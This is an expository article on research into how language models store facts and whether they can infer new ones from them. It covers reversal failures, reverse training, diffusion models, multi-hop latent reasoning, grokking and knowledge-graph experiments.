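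Storing more facts can also delay recall. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) trained looped models on 20,000, 50,000 or 100,000 invented biographies and measured how much information about each fact they could read from the models after each loop. In models with eight loops, nearly all of this information was available after about four loops with the smallest set and seven with the largest, though the final amount was almost the same.

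This suggests one way storing more could harm inference, since a model that recalls a fact on the seventh loop has only one loop left to use it. But the delay depended on how the models were trained. When Massoli and colleagues trained them to give the right answer after every loop, almost all the information was available after the first loop in all eight configurations they tested.

### The regularities that invented people lack

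The obvious objection to these experiments is that real facts are related to one another in ways that the invented ones are not. Allen-Zhu and Li, who note that they did no fact-checking, include in their data Alondra Bennett Rooney, who was born in 1909 and studied data science, and Carlos Jameson Stokes, who works for United Airlines and was born in 2088. In Wikidata, a person's birth year can help predict their profession, and their name can help predict their native language, whereas an invented person's name is no help in predicting their university.

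This independence is useful for measuring storage. Zucchet and colleagues chose similar biographies partly because no fact in them follows from another, so a right answer has to come from memory. But independence also removes most of the ways memorisation could help with inference. A model that learns the universities of another million people gains no evidence about the university of the next one. The biographies therefore cannot show whether storing more real facts would help a model infer missing ones from surface correlations. This limitation matters less for the tests in Part 3.2, which supply the necessary facts and a rule for using them. Models that answer immediately still fail those tests.

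Allen-Zhu and Li reply to part of the objection with biographies written by Meta's model Llama, which read more like real ones. The main results on recall also held for these biographies. For example, adding celebrities raised accuracy on the other people from 10.0% to 76.3%. However, the facts in them are the same random combinations.

Allen-Zhu's more general defence, in Part 4.1, is an analogy with physics, where frictionless planes and vacuum chambers reveal principles that everyday conditions obscure. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested whether small experiments with artificial data had correctly predicted which designs would do better in 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The predictions largely held. For example, adding layers that mix information between neighbouring words improved ordinary models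 at every size.

The larger models also had trouble with a very simple inference. Allen-Zhu gave them three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. All the facts were in the prompt, so storage was not the problem. Guessing among the three years would give the right answer a third of the time. The 8-billion-parameter models without loops or other unusual designs were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the statements.

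This is good evidence that small artificial experiments can predict how different designs will compare on real text. It does not answer the objection about regularities, because Allen-Zhu did not vary how strongly the facts in the training data depended on one another. Testing that would require invented facts that follow known rules, so that a model could memorise some and infer the rest.

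## Facts asked in reverse

Reversing a stored fact takes only one premise, so a model that has memorised which film Daphne Barrington directed has all the information it needs to name that film's director. Yet models that predict text from left to right almost always fail to do this, which makes it the clearest known case of models storing a fact without inferring what follows from it.

### Invented people and real parents

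Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent people with descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, meaning that they gave a model already trained on ordinary text some further training. Thirty facts always had the name first and thirty others always had the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in new wordings and in both orders. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

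| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The zeros are harder to dismiss, since guessing at random among the thirty names would be right 3.3% of the time.

A model could get closer to the right answer without improving its exact-match score, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, which covered four model sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters.

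More data did not help either. The training set already included thirty other facts in both orders, so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible. In a larger version, with 100 facts of each kind and 100 wordings of each fact, the smallest GPT-3 recalled 99.9% of the names in the trained order and none in reverse. Varied wording made stored facts much easier to recall in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but here it helped only in the trained order.

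The problem also occurs, in a milder form, with facts about real people. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named 79% of them, giving 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity in 33% of cases, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first, so the gap is wider than the two percentages suggest.

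This test is less conclusive than the one with invented people, because GPT-4's training text is unknown and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold information about private individuals. But the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

### Why training works in one direction

When a model is trained to predict the title after "Daphne Barrington directed", any error changes what the model produces when given her name. The title is the answer here, not part of the input, so the error doesn't directly change what the model produces when given the title.

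A very simple model makes this precise. Suppose that it holds a separate score s(x, t) for each token t that might follow token x. The probability that B follows A is

p(B | A) = e^s(A, B) / Σₜ e^s(A, t).

Training on the sequence "A B" reduces the loss L = −log p(B | A), whose slopes are

- ∂L/∂s(A, B) = p(B | A) − 1, which is negative, so the score of B after A rises
- ∂L/∂s(A, t) = p(t | A) for every other token t, so all the other scores after A fall
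- ∂L/∂s(B, t) = 0 for every t, so the scores after B stay as they were.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for two-token sequences. If all scores start at zero and there are 10,000 tokens, p(B | A) approaches 1 during training, but p(A | B) stays at 1 in 10,000 however long training lasts.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove a stronger result in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*. They train a simplified model on many pairs in both orders and on one pair in only one order. If the vectors representing the tokens are long enough, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the loss on the missing reversal stays high, so training on the other pairs in both orders does not help the model reverse this one.

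Real models store facts in shared parameters rather than keeping a separate score for every pair of tokens, so training in one direction could affect the other. But Zhu and colleagues found only a weak connection in their experiments. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a left-to-right model from scratch on 19,800 artificial facts in both directions and 200 in one direction only. Its accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was still close to zero.

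### The same fact in the prompt

GPT-3 could reverse a fact when Berglund and colleagues put it in the prompt. Given three worked examples, every size of the model reversed 100% of the facts in both directions, except the smallest, which reversed 96.7% in one direction. Even a model with 350 million parameters can therefore apply the rule for reversing a fact. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled tests on knowledge graphs. It attributes reversal failures to word order, not to a poor grasp of inverse relations.

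A model could infer the reversed fact either while learning the original or when asked for it. The unchanged probabilities suggest that GPT-3 did not store the reversed fact during training. To infer it when asked, a model must first recall the original, but a question that mentions only the film gives it no way to look up the director.

Writing out intermediate steps doesn't necessarily solve this. Jeon and colleagues point out that these steps help a model work with information it can already recall. A model could find the country whose capital is Paris by going through the countries it knows and recalling the capital of each. To find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son the same way, it would have to go through every person whose mother it knows.

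### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) reverse the word order but keep names intact, so that "Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Tom Cruise". Another version cuts the text into random segments and reverses their order.

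On invented celebrities, training with random segments of text in reverse order raised a 7-billion-parameter model's reverse accuracy from 0% to 99% when the answer was a name, and from 4% to 70% when it was a description. In a test with artificial five-word names, accuracy was 2% when the order of all the words was reversed and 100% when the names were kept intact. Models trained with reversed text could name an invented person from a full set of biographical facts but not from a birth date alone.

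The method doubles the computation needed for each text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks after training on random reversed segments, compared with 49.4% after ordinary training with the same total computation. Ordinary training on the same amount of text gave 47.5%, so the method is more attractive when text is scarce. On real celebrities, the best version raised accuracy at naming the celebrity from the parent only from 0.9% to 3.6%, and accuracy at naming the parent from the celebrity fell from 1.6% to 0.8%.

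I think this remedy relies on storage, because the model trains on each fact in both directions. It may still have to transfer the fact from reversed text to normal wording, but it no longer has to infer the reverse direction from the forward one.

### Predicting hidden words

BERT and similar models learn by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. When the hidden word is a name at the start of a sentence, the model is trained to predict that name from the description that follows.

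Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether this practice makes the difference. BERT correctly answered 86.4% of reversed questions about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. When the researchers never hid the name the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0%. The same happened with two other data sets, and with a left-to-right model trained to restore hidden words.

They also looked for signs that a model stores a fact and its reverse together. For a sample of 20 facts, the internal states for the two directions were far apart, which suggests two separate entries. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that reversed facts take up as much room as unrelated ones. But the analysis could have missed a more complicated link between the two entries.

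In the Wikidata experiment, He and colleagues calculated the loss only on the object of each triple, so neither T5 nor LLaMA-2 practised producing the subject from the object. T5's ability to read a question in both directions is unlikely to have helped. Given the experiments above, the flat scores on their 1,050 inverse questions would be expected even if the questions had no faults.

### Diffusion language models

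A diffusion language model applies the same idea to writing whole texts. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, LLaDA. They hid a random share of the tokens in each training text, anywhere from none to all, and trained the model to restore them. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps, in no fixed order.

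Nie and colleagues tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, asking for either the next line or the previous one.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA is almost equally good at giving the previous line and the next line, but mostly because it is much worse than Qwen2.5 at giving the next line. Its lead over Qwen2.5 on previous lines is 4.4 points, which could be chance with 496 questions. LLaDA had also trained on about an eighth as much text as Qwen2.5, so its method may not be the reason for its lower score on next lines.

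Jeon and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fine-tuning several models on facts stated in only one direction. Their data sets included T-REx, a collection of triples, and Berglund and colleagues' set of celebrities and their parents.

| Model | Type | T-REx, as trained | T-REx, reversed | Parent-to-child facts, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
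| LLaMA-3.1 8B | left to right | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | left to right | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | left to right | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The diffusion models did far better, though not perfectly. Dream started out as a left-to-right model, which may explain its lower score on T-REx. *DiffER* (2026) also finds that diffusion models remain prone to the reversal curse, partly because their training data favours one direction.

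Hiding words does not fully explain the improvement. A model that fills in the name in "___ directed A Journey Through Time" has practised going from title to name, but with the gap before the title, whereas a reversed question puts the gap after it. Jeon and colleagues show that a one-layer model can store the link from title to name independently of position, while position affects only how strongly the model attends to the title, so practice with one arrangement also helps with the other.

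As LLaDA trained on forward facts alone, it gave steadily higher probability to the correct answers when those facts were asked in reverse. Memorisation and inference improved together, unlike in GPT-3. Whether further memorisation helps can therefore depend on how a model is trained.

The drawback is that diffusion language models are less established than left-to-right ones. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA remained behind strong left-to-right models such as Qwen2.5, and describes a successor that performs substantially better.

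### Inference in a left-to-right model

One recent experiment obtained reversals from a left-to-right model without showing it any reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. For each couple, the training data contained three statements:

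- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

None of these goes from Bob to Alice, yet the model correctly completed "The wife of Bob is" for about half of the couples, compared with almost none after training on the husbands alone. This is probably because "Alice's husband" and "Bob" lead to the same name, so the model learns to treat them alike and carries over what it has learned about the wife.

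This is real inference, and more training on the stored fact improved it. Accuracy was highest when the first statement appeared six times as often as the others. But the method is fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% for one-token names but 10% for three-token names, and it ranged from 12% to 55% depending on a single training setting. Replacing the second statement with "The name of Alice is Alice" removed the effect. The models also tended to copy the name in the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

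### How far the problem persists

When Jeon and colleagues taught facts in one direction to Qwen-3.5 4B, a small reasoning model from 2026, it still failed almost completely when asked for them in reverse. No comparable test of the largest current models appears to have been published. Size made no difference between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect that size alone has solved the problem since.

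Users may rarely notice this failure, because common facts appear in both orders in the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* reports that forward and reverse accuracy become nearly identical once a model has been trained on both orders. A current model that names Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may have learned the answer directly, since Berglund and colleagues' paper puts her name before his. The problem should be worst for obscure facts, which may appear only once and which a knowledge base is also most likely to lack.

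### What one premise can show

If memorising a fact were enough to infer its reverse, a model's accuracy on reversed facts would match its memorisation rate. But GPT-3 recalled nearly all of one set of facts and reversed almost none. Missing facts cannot explain that gap, and neither can difficulty combining facts, because each reversal requires only one fact.

But a model that fails at reversal may still infer other missing facts. A reversed question starts from the object of the stored fact, whereas many questions about missing facts start from the subject. To find Astrid Lindgren's country of birth, a model can start from her name, just as it did when it learned her birthplace. Guessing a fact from the name itself also starts from the subject.

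A language model is also least necessary for adding inverse facts to a knowledge base. A short program can reverse every suitable triple without error and add the results to the training data, though this means more facts to store.

A model that goes from Lindgren to Vimmerby and from Vimmerby to Sweden uses both stored facts in the direction it learned them, so it does not have to reverse either one. Zhu and colleagues still predict that a model will struggle to go from Lindgren to Sweden in a single step, because learning that B follows A and that C follows B does not by itself strengthen the link from A to C.

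## Joining two stored facts

To give Astrid Lindgren's country of birth immediately, a model must look up her birthplace and then that town's country in a single pass through its layers. Models can learn to do this, but it takes far more than memorising the two facts.

### Two lookups in one pass

LLaMA-2-7b has 32 layers, and the version with 70 billion parameters has 80. Each layer changes the model's internal state and passes it on to the next, and nothing flows back. To answer the question about Lindgren at once, a model has to work roughly like this:

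1. The lower layers combine "Lindgren" with "born" and retrieve the middle entity, Vimmerby.
2. The internal state carries Vimmerby upwards, together with the request for a country.
3. The upper layers use both to retrieve Sweden.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) gives evidence for the first of these steps in pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took a model's internal state partway through a two-step question and copied it into a separate prompt that made the model describe it in words. The middle entity already appeared in descriptions of states from the early layers.

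A model that stores both premises can still fail to join them if the layers holding them are in the wrong order, as Johnston and colleagues described. If it retrieves Vimmerby in layer 12 but stores the town's country only in layers 5 to 8, it can answer a direct question about Vimmerby but not the one about Lindgren.

The order of facts across a model's layers cannot be the only obstacle, however. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, two facts would be in the right order about half the time. A model would then answer about half of its two-step questions correctly, or more if it stored some facts in several places, but models often do much worse.

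### Inference long after memorisation

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on invented facts and kept training it long after it had memorised them. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, or 40,000 basic facts in all. They then joined pairs of basic facts to get derived ones. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give the year in which Barack's wife was born.

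The training data contained every basic fact and, in the main experiment, about 270,000 derived facts, or 7.2 for each basic fact available for derivations. The test used derived facts that were not in the training data, though their premises were, both as basic facts and as parts of other derivations.

After 14,000 training steps, the model had memorised more than 99% of the training data, but its best test score up to then was 9.2%. Wang and colleagues continued training it, and the score kept rising until it was almost perfect, after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late rise grokking.

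The memorisation rate stayed above 99% while accuracy on unseen derived facts rose from under 10% to nearly 100%. The additional training therefore improved inference without storing any more of the training facts, and the two abilities were almost uncorrelated for most of the run.

This is far more training than in the Wikidata experiment. At 512 examples per step, 14,000 steps are about 23 passes through the data, and 50 times as many steps are more than 1,100 passes. He and colleagues' models made 6 or 15 passes and had not finished memorising, so their results cannot show what happens to inference after memorisation is complete.

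Wang and colleagues examined what changed inside the model by replacing single internal states with states from slightly different questions and checking whether the answer changed. By the time the model had memorised its training data, the middle entity already appeared halfway up the layers but had little influence on the answer. The model was mostly recalling each derived fact as a separate item. During the long period that followed, the upper layers gradually learned to use the middle entity for a second lookup.

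The likely reason is that joining facts is cheaper than storing all the conclusions. Let A be the number of basic facts that take part in derivations and φ the number of derived facts in the training data for each of them. The two methods then need to store

memorising everything: A + φA facts

joining: at most 2A facts.

Joining can require storing up to 2A facts, because the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up. With A = 38,000 and φ = 7.2, memorising everything requires storing 311,600 facts, while joining requires at most 76,000. A model memorises first because it can do so one item at a time. But training also included weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters and so favours joining, since it needs to store less in them. When Wang and colleagues made weight decay stronger, the rise in accuracy came sooner.

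This explanation predicts that the ratio φ should matter and that the number of facts should not, and the results match. When entities were added but the ratio stayed at 9, inference lagged behind memorisation by about as much as before. When the ratio was raised to 18, the model reached 96.7% on the test before it had finished memorising. However, 18 is close to the maximum possible ratio. With 20 facts per entity, of which 5% were kept out of the derivations, at most 19 derived facts exist for each basic one, so the training data already contained about 95% of everything that could be derived.

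Larger models behaved in the same way and needed fewer steps, even though they have more room to store every conclusion separately.

### Facts that no derivation has used

Wang and colleagues kept 2,000 of the basic facts out of all training derivations. The model memorised these facts along with the rest, but its accuracy at joining two of them was still zero after 2 million steps, when it could join the other facts almost perfectly.

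The upper layers explain this too. Training leads them to store a copy of a fact only if it is the second step of some derived fact in the training data. If no training example used Vimmerby's country in that way, the model stores it only in the lower layers, where it cannot be used to answer a question about Lindgren. Accuracy on such facts improved when Wang and colleagues made different layers share the same parameters, so that a fact stored for one layer was available to the others.

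Comparisons are easier. In another experiment, the model learned from examples to say which of two entities had the higher value on an attribute such as age. Here too it succeeded only after long training, but it could then also compare entities using facts that had not appeared in any training comparison. The two lookups don't depend on each other, so the lower layers can do both at once and the upper layers only have to compare the results.

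This difference helps explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's models, when answering immediately, were much better at comparing two people's birth months than the luckiness of their majors. A birth month takes one lookup per person, whereas luckiness takes two, first from name to major and then from major to score.

For a knowledge base, the failure on unused facts is more worrying than the long training. The entities with the most gaps are usually obscure, and facts about them are the least likely to have appeared in any derivation. Wikidata also records few facts that follow from others, so the ratio φ for a rule such as inferring country of birth from birthplace may be close to zero in its triples. These conditions make the ceiling on compositional questions in the Wikidata experiment unsurprising, although its models had seen many derived facts in ordinary text.

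### Three and four steps

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how many training examples a model needs as the chain of facts gets longer. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, from scratch on facts about 500 invented people. Each person had 20 relations to other people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". They also trained the model on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" and tested it on questions it had not seen.

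The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those tried, at which accuracy passed 80%. Only one number was tried for two steps.

| Steps | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% | 100% |

The change from failure to success was abrupt. With 100,000 three-step questions the model scored 4.9%, and with a million four-step questions it scored 6.3%. The training data contained the same 10,000 facts about people in every case, so a model's score could rise from almost nothing to 100% through more practice in joining those facts, without any new ones.

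The model needs most of its training examples because relations can be combined in so many ways. With 20 relations available at each step, a four-step question has 160,000 possible combinations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the two steps closest to the starting person, 20,000 examples were enough for the model to learn four-step questions, even though it still had to join four facts.

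The order of training also made a large difference. With a curriculum that started with two-step questions, then added three-step and finally four-step ones, the model needed only 100,000 four-step questions, plus 132,000 easier ones, instead of 2 million. The same easier questions helped little when the researchers mixed them in from the beginning. With the curriculum, the model developed the lookup for the first step early and built on it in later stages, whereas without one it had to develop the whole chain at once.

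Longer chains also need more layers. Yao and colleagues varied the depth of the model on a smaller data set, with 250 people and 10 relations, using amounts of data that were sufficient for 12 layers:

| Layers | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

Changing the internal state of a 12-layer model that had learned four-step questions showed that it handled the steps in the same order. The person at the first step mattered mainly in the first layer, the next person in the second and third layers, and later people in higher layers.

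They also prove a lower limit on depth. If the model's attention pattern (which words it draws on at each point) does not depend on the person in the question, then for some sets of relations the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where k is the number of steps, p the number of bits used for each number, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads, the units that move information between words. The limit grows in proportion to k, but it is extremely loose. For a model of GPT-2's width with 12 heads and 16-bit numbers, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the formula permits a one-layer model to answer four-step questions. The table is much better evidence that depth matters in practice.

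Larger versions of GPT-2, with up to 770 million parameters, needed as many examples as the smallest one, and a GPT-2 that had already been trained on ordinary text needed at least as many. These models are all small by current standards, but the result suggests that extra capacity for storing facts is a poor substitute for examples of how to join them.

### Facts learned in separate documents

Most of the models in these two studies had trained only on invented facts. Balesni and colleagues tested whether much larger models, already trained on ordinary text, could join new facts learned separately. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about 693 invented couples. A model might learn from one training example that Russ is married to Hay, and from another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The test question was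 where Russ's spouse was born.

For 450 of the couples, the training data also included the two-step question and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn the task. The test used the other 243 couples, for which the training data included only the separate facts.

All four models could recall the separate facts, and they did well on the two-step questions when they could first write that Russ's spouse is Hay. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could also measure the loss for Llama and Qwen. The loss on the correct city was almost the same as the loss on a city taken at random from the other answers, so both models gave the two cities about the same probability.

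The test was hard, so this result may overstate the limits of large models. The facts about the 243 couples never appeared in any derivation, and Wang and colleagues' model failed completely on facts of that kind even after it had learned to join others. The ratio of derived to basic facts was also low, at one to two for each demonstrated couple, compared with 7.2 to one in the grokking experiment.

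Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the model failed because its layers stored the facts in the wrong order. They trained Llama 3 8B in stages, training only its lower layers on the marriages and only the layers above them on the birthplaces. This should have put each fact where a two-step question needs it, but accuracy without written steps did not improve. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, so this is not a clean test, but it suggests that having the facts in the right layers is not enough.

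Their own explanation is that the middle entity plays two roles. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer when it learns about the marriage, and to process "Hay" in a question when it learns about the birthplace. The internal state that leads a model to write a name may differ from the state it forms on reading that name. If so, the first lookup produces a state that the second cannot use. Writing the name down solves this problem because the model then receives its own answer as ordinary input. It also solves the problem of layers, since the second lookup can start again from the first layer.

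Two changes made immediate answers possible. One was to put both facts in the same training document, with the marriage first. The resulting answers may not be inference, because a model trained on a text that contains "Russ" and later "Showing" can learn to connect them directly. The other change was to skip training on the facts and put them in the prompt, among facts about ten other couples. The model then has to join the facts but does not have to retrieve them from its parameters.

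The most encouraging result came from combining newly taught facts with ones the model already knew. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who created that language or when it first appeared. The model had learned the new facts almost perfectly and already knew about 65% of the old ones. It answered about 20% of the two-step questions correctly without writing out the intermediate step. It could hardly have answered correctly without knowing the second fact, so it joined the two facts in roughly 30% of the cases where it knew both.

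Balesni and colleagues leave open why a model can join a new fact to an old one but not to another new one. The model may have a copy of the old facts in its upper layers because ordinary text had often used them in longer chains of reasoning, which would fit the grokking experiment. If so, a model that trains on Wikidata should find Lindgren's country of birth more easily than the birthplace of a little-known person's little-known spouse. The model probably already knew which country Lindgren's birth town is in, while both facts about the couple would be new.

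### Size and the second step

In the grokking experiment, the model learned the first lookup long before the second. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, found a similar imbalance in LLaMA-2, the model family that He and colleagues used. They wrote 45,595 two-step prompts from Wikidata facts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle entity is Stevie Wonder.

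To test the first step, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name became more prominent in the model's internal state. To test the second, they pushed the internal state slightly further towards Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Each would happen half the time by chance. The figures are for the layer with the strongest effect.

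| Model | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% | 64% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 72% | 65% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 78% | 61% |

A tenfold increase in model size improved the first step, working out whom the question was about, by seven points, but did not improve the second, using that information. Yang and colleagues connect this with earlier work in which models, as they grew, improved faster on single facts than on questions that join them.

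These percentages measure how often an effect has the right direction, however small, not how often the model answers correctly. The method also examines one layer at a time, so it would miss a lookup that the model spreads over several. The averages also hide large differences between types of question. For prompts about the president of the country with a particular national anthem, both steps showed the expected effect in more than 80% of cases at every model size. Text about countries probably mentions these facts together far more often than text about singers mentions their mothers.

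### Newer models

The largest current models are clearly better at this. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests models on questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro was right on 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. If each join succeeded 60% of the time, three-step accuracy would be 36%, so longer chains seem to add little difficulty beyond the extra join. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5, so the ability does not improve with every release.

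OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without written steps when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. Better pretraining also gives a model more facts, so the amount a model knows and its ability to join facts can increase together across models. That does not show that one causes the other, because the same text supplies facts, examples of joining them and, in some cases, the finished conclusions.

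Smaller-scale pretraining is not enough. In Allen-Zhu's test with birth years in the prompt, every model below 8 billion parameters scored within five points of guessing, even without unrelated text in between. Yet every model could repeat a directly stated year at least 99% of the time, so the difficulty was the extra step. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple two-step examples into the training text early, so that this prepares a model to join facts while it is still learning them.

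## Knowledge graphs with hidden rules: when a larger model does worse

Larger models can store more facts, and little of the evidence so far suggests that their size harms inference. But in *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the grokking experiment) trained models of 13 sizes on only triples and found that, beyond a certain size, larger models were worse at inferring missing triples.

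### Triples without names

Their real-world data came from FB15K-237, a sample of Freebase with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. That total seems to include triples that researchers normally hold out for testing. *Inducing Interpretability in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives the usual split as 272,115 triples for training, 17,535 for tuning and 20,466 for testing, which add up to 310,116.

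Wang and colleagues replaced every name with a random number, so the fact that *American History X* is one of Netflix's drama films became (1254, 22, 765). The models could not guess anything from a name, and because they started untrained, they could not have read the answer beforehand. These two possibilities are among the main complications in the Wikidata experiment.

The models used the same design as Llama and had between 0.3 million and 1.3 billion parameters. At 1,024 triples per step, 10,000 steps amount to about 33 passes through FB15K-237. Each model was tested on 1,000 unseen triples. For each triple, it had to pick the right object from ten options without writing intermediate steps. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

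An unseen triple from Freebase may not follow from any other facts. A model can also beat 10% without combining any, for example by choosing the option that most often appears as the object of that relation. Wang and colleagues therefore also made artificial graphs governed by known rules. One of their examples is that if A is a neighbour of B, and B is located in C, then A is located in C. They grew each graph as follows:

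1. Draw a set of random rules, each of which chains two to four relations to give another.
2. Create a few entities and facts that satisfy each rule.
3. Add new entities one at a time, linking them preferably to entities that already have many links.
4. At regular intervals, add every fact that follows from the rules.
5. Select the training triples, with a chosen ratio of derivable facts to other facts, and keep 1,000 derivable facts for the test.

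The models were trained on the triples but not the rules. Every test fact followed from facts in the training data, so missing premises could not explain a wrong answer. The standard graph had 100,000 triples, 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 50 rules. In 10,000 training steps, the models went through it about 102 times.

### The U-shaped curve

On FB15K-237, the loss on the training triples fell steadily as the models got larger, so larger models memorised more. The loss on unseen triples fell at first and then rose, giving a U-shaped curve. The curve had the same shape on the artificial graphs.

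The effect on accuracy was smaller. Wang and colleagues describe only a slight drop on FB15K-237 for models larger than the best size. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error can reach three percentage points, so a slight drop is weak evidence by itself.

Loss and accuracy can diverge because the loss depends on the probability of the right object among all possible answers, not just the ten options. Suppose a small model gives the right object a probability of 10% and the other nine options less. It answers correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.3. A larger model might give the right object only 1%, the other options even less, and nearly all the rest to an entity outside the ten. It still picks the right option, but its loss is 4.6. Part of the U-shape could therefore come from overconfidence, which Zucchet and colleagues also saw in models that had begun to store individual facts.

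The first version of the paper, posted in April 2025, concludes that too many parameters can impair reasoning "due to excessive memorization". It defines the best size as the one with the lowest test loss. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adds that larger models can match a model of the best size if training stops early enough, and that the harm comes with prolonged training.

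The later version's theory also defines the best size differently, as the smallest size that comes within a small margin of the lowest possible loss. It uses the lowest loss a model reached at any point in training, even if the loss later rose. By this definition, a model larger than the best size may be just as good at inference.

Someone who cares only about inference can easily use early stopping, by holding back some known triples and ending training when the model performs best on them. Early stopping is less attractive to someone who also wants the model to recall what it has read, because the model memorises many of the remaining facts in later passes. In this experiment, inference conflicts with complete memorisation by a large model, which is a narrower conflict than one between inference and model size.

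Some of the larger models also had fewer layers than smaller ones. The model with 5.3 million parameters had eight layers, while the next size up, with 10.5 million, had four. Near the top of the range, the model with 336 million parameters had 32 layers and the one with 671 million had 16. Yao and colleagues found that models need more layers to join more facts, so this may have put some of the larger models at a disadvantage. All sizes used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others.

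### Which facts helped

Wang and colleagues then varied the artificial graphs one property at a time.

| Property | Range | Best model size | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | up to 10,000 | fell, then stable after 4,000 steps | best result unchanged |
| Triples | 10,000 to 100,000 | rose | improved |
| Rules | 5 to 50 | no clear change | best with 20 rules |
| Relations | 10 to 100 | rose | generally improved |
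| Ratio of derivable facts to others | 0.1 to 0.9 | rose, then levelled off | improved, then levelled off |
| Entities, with triples in proportion | 1,000 to 10,000 | rose | test loss got worse |

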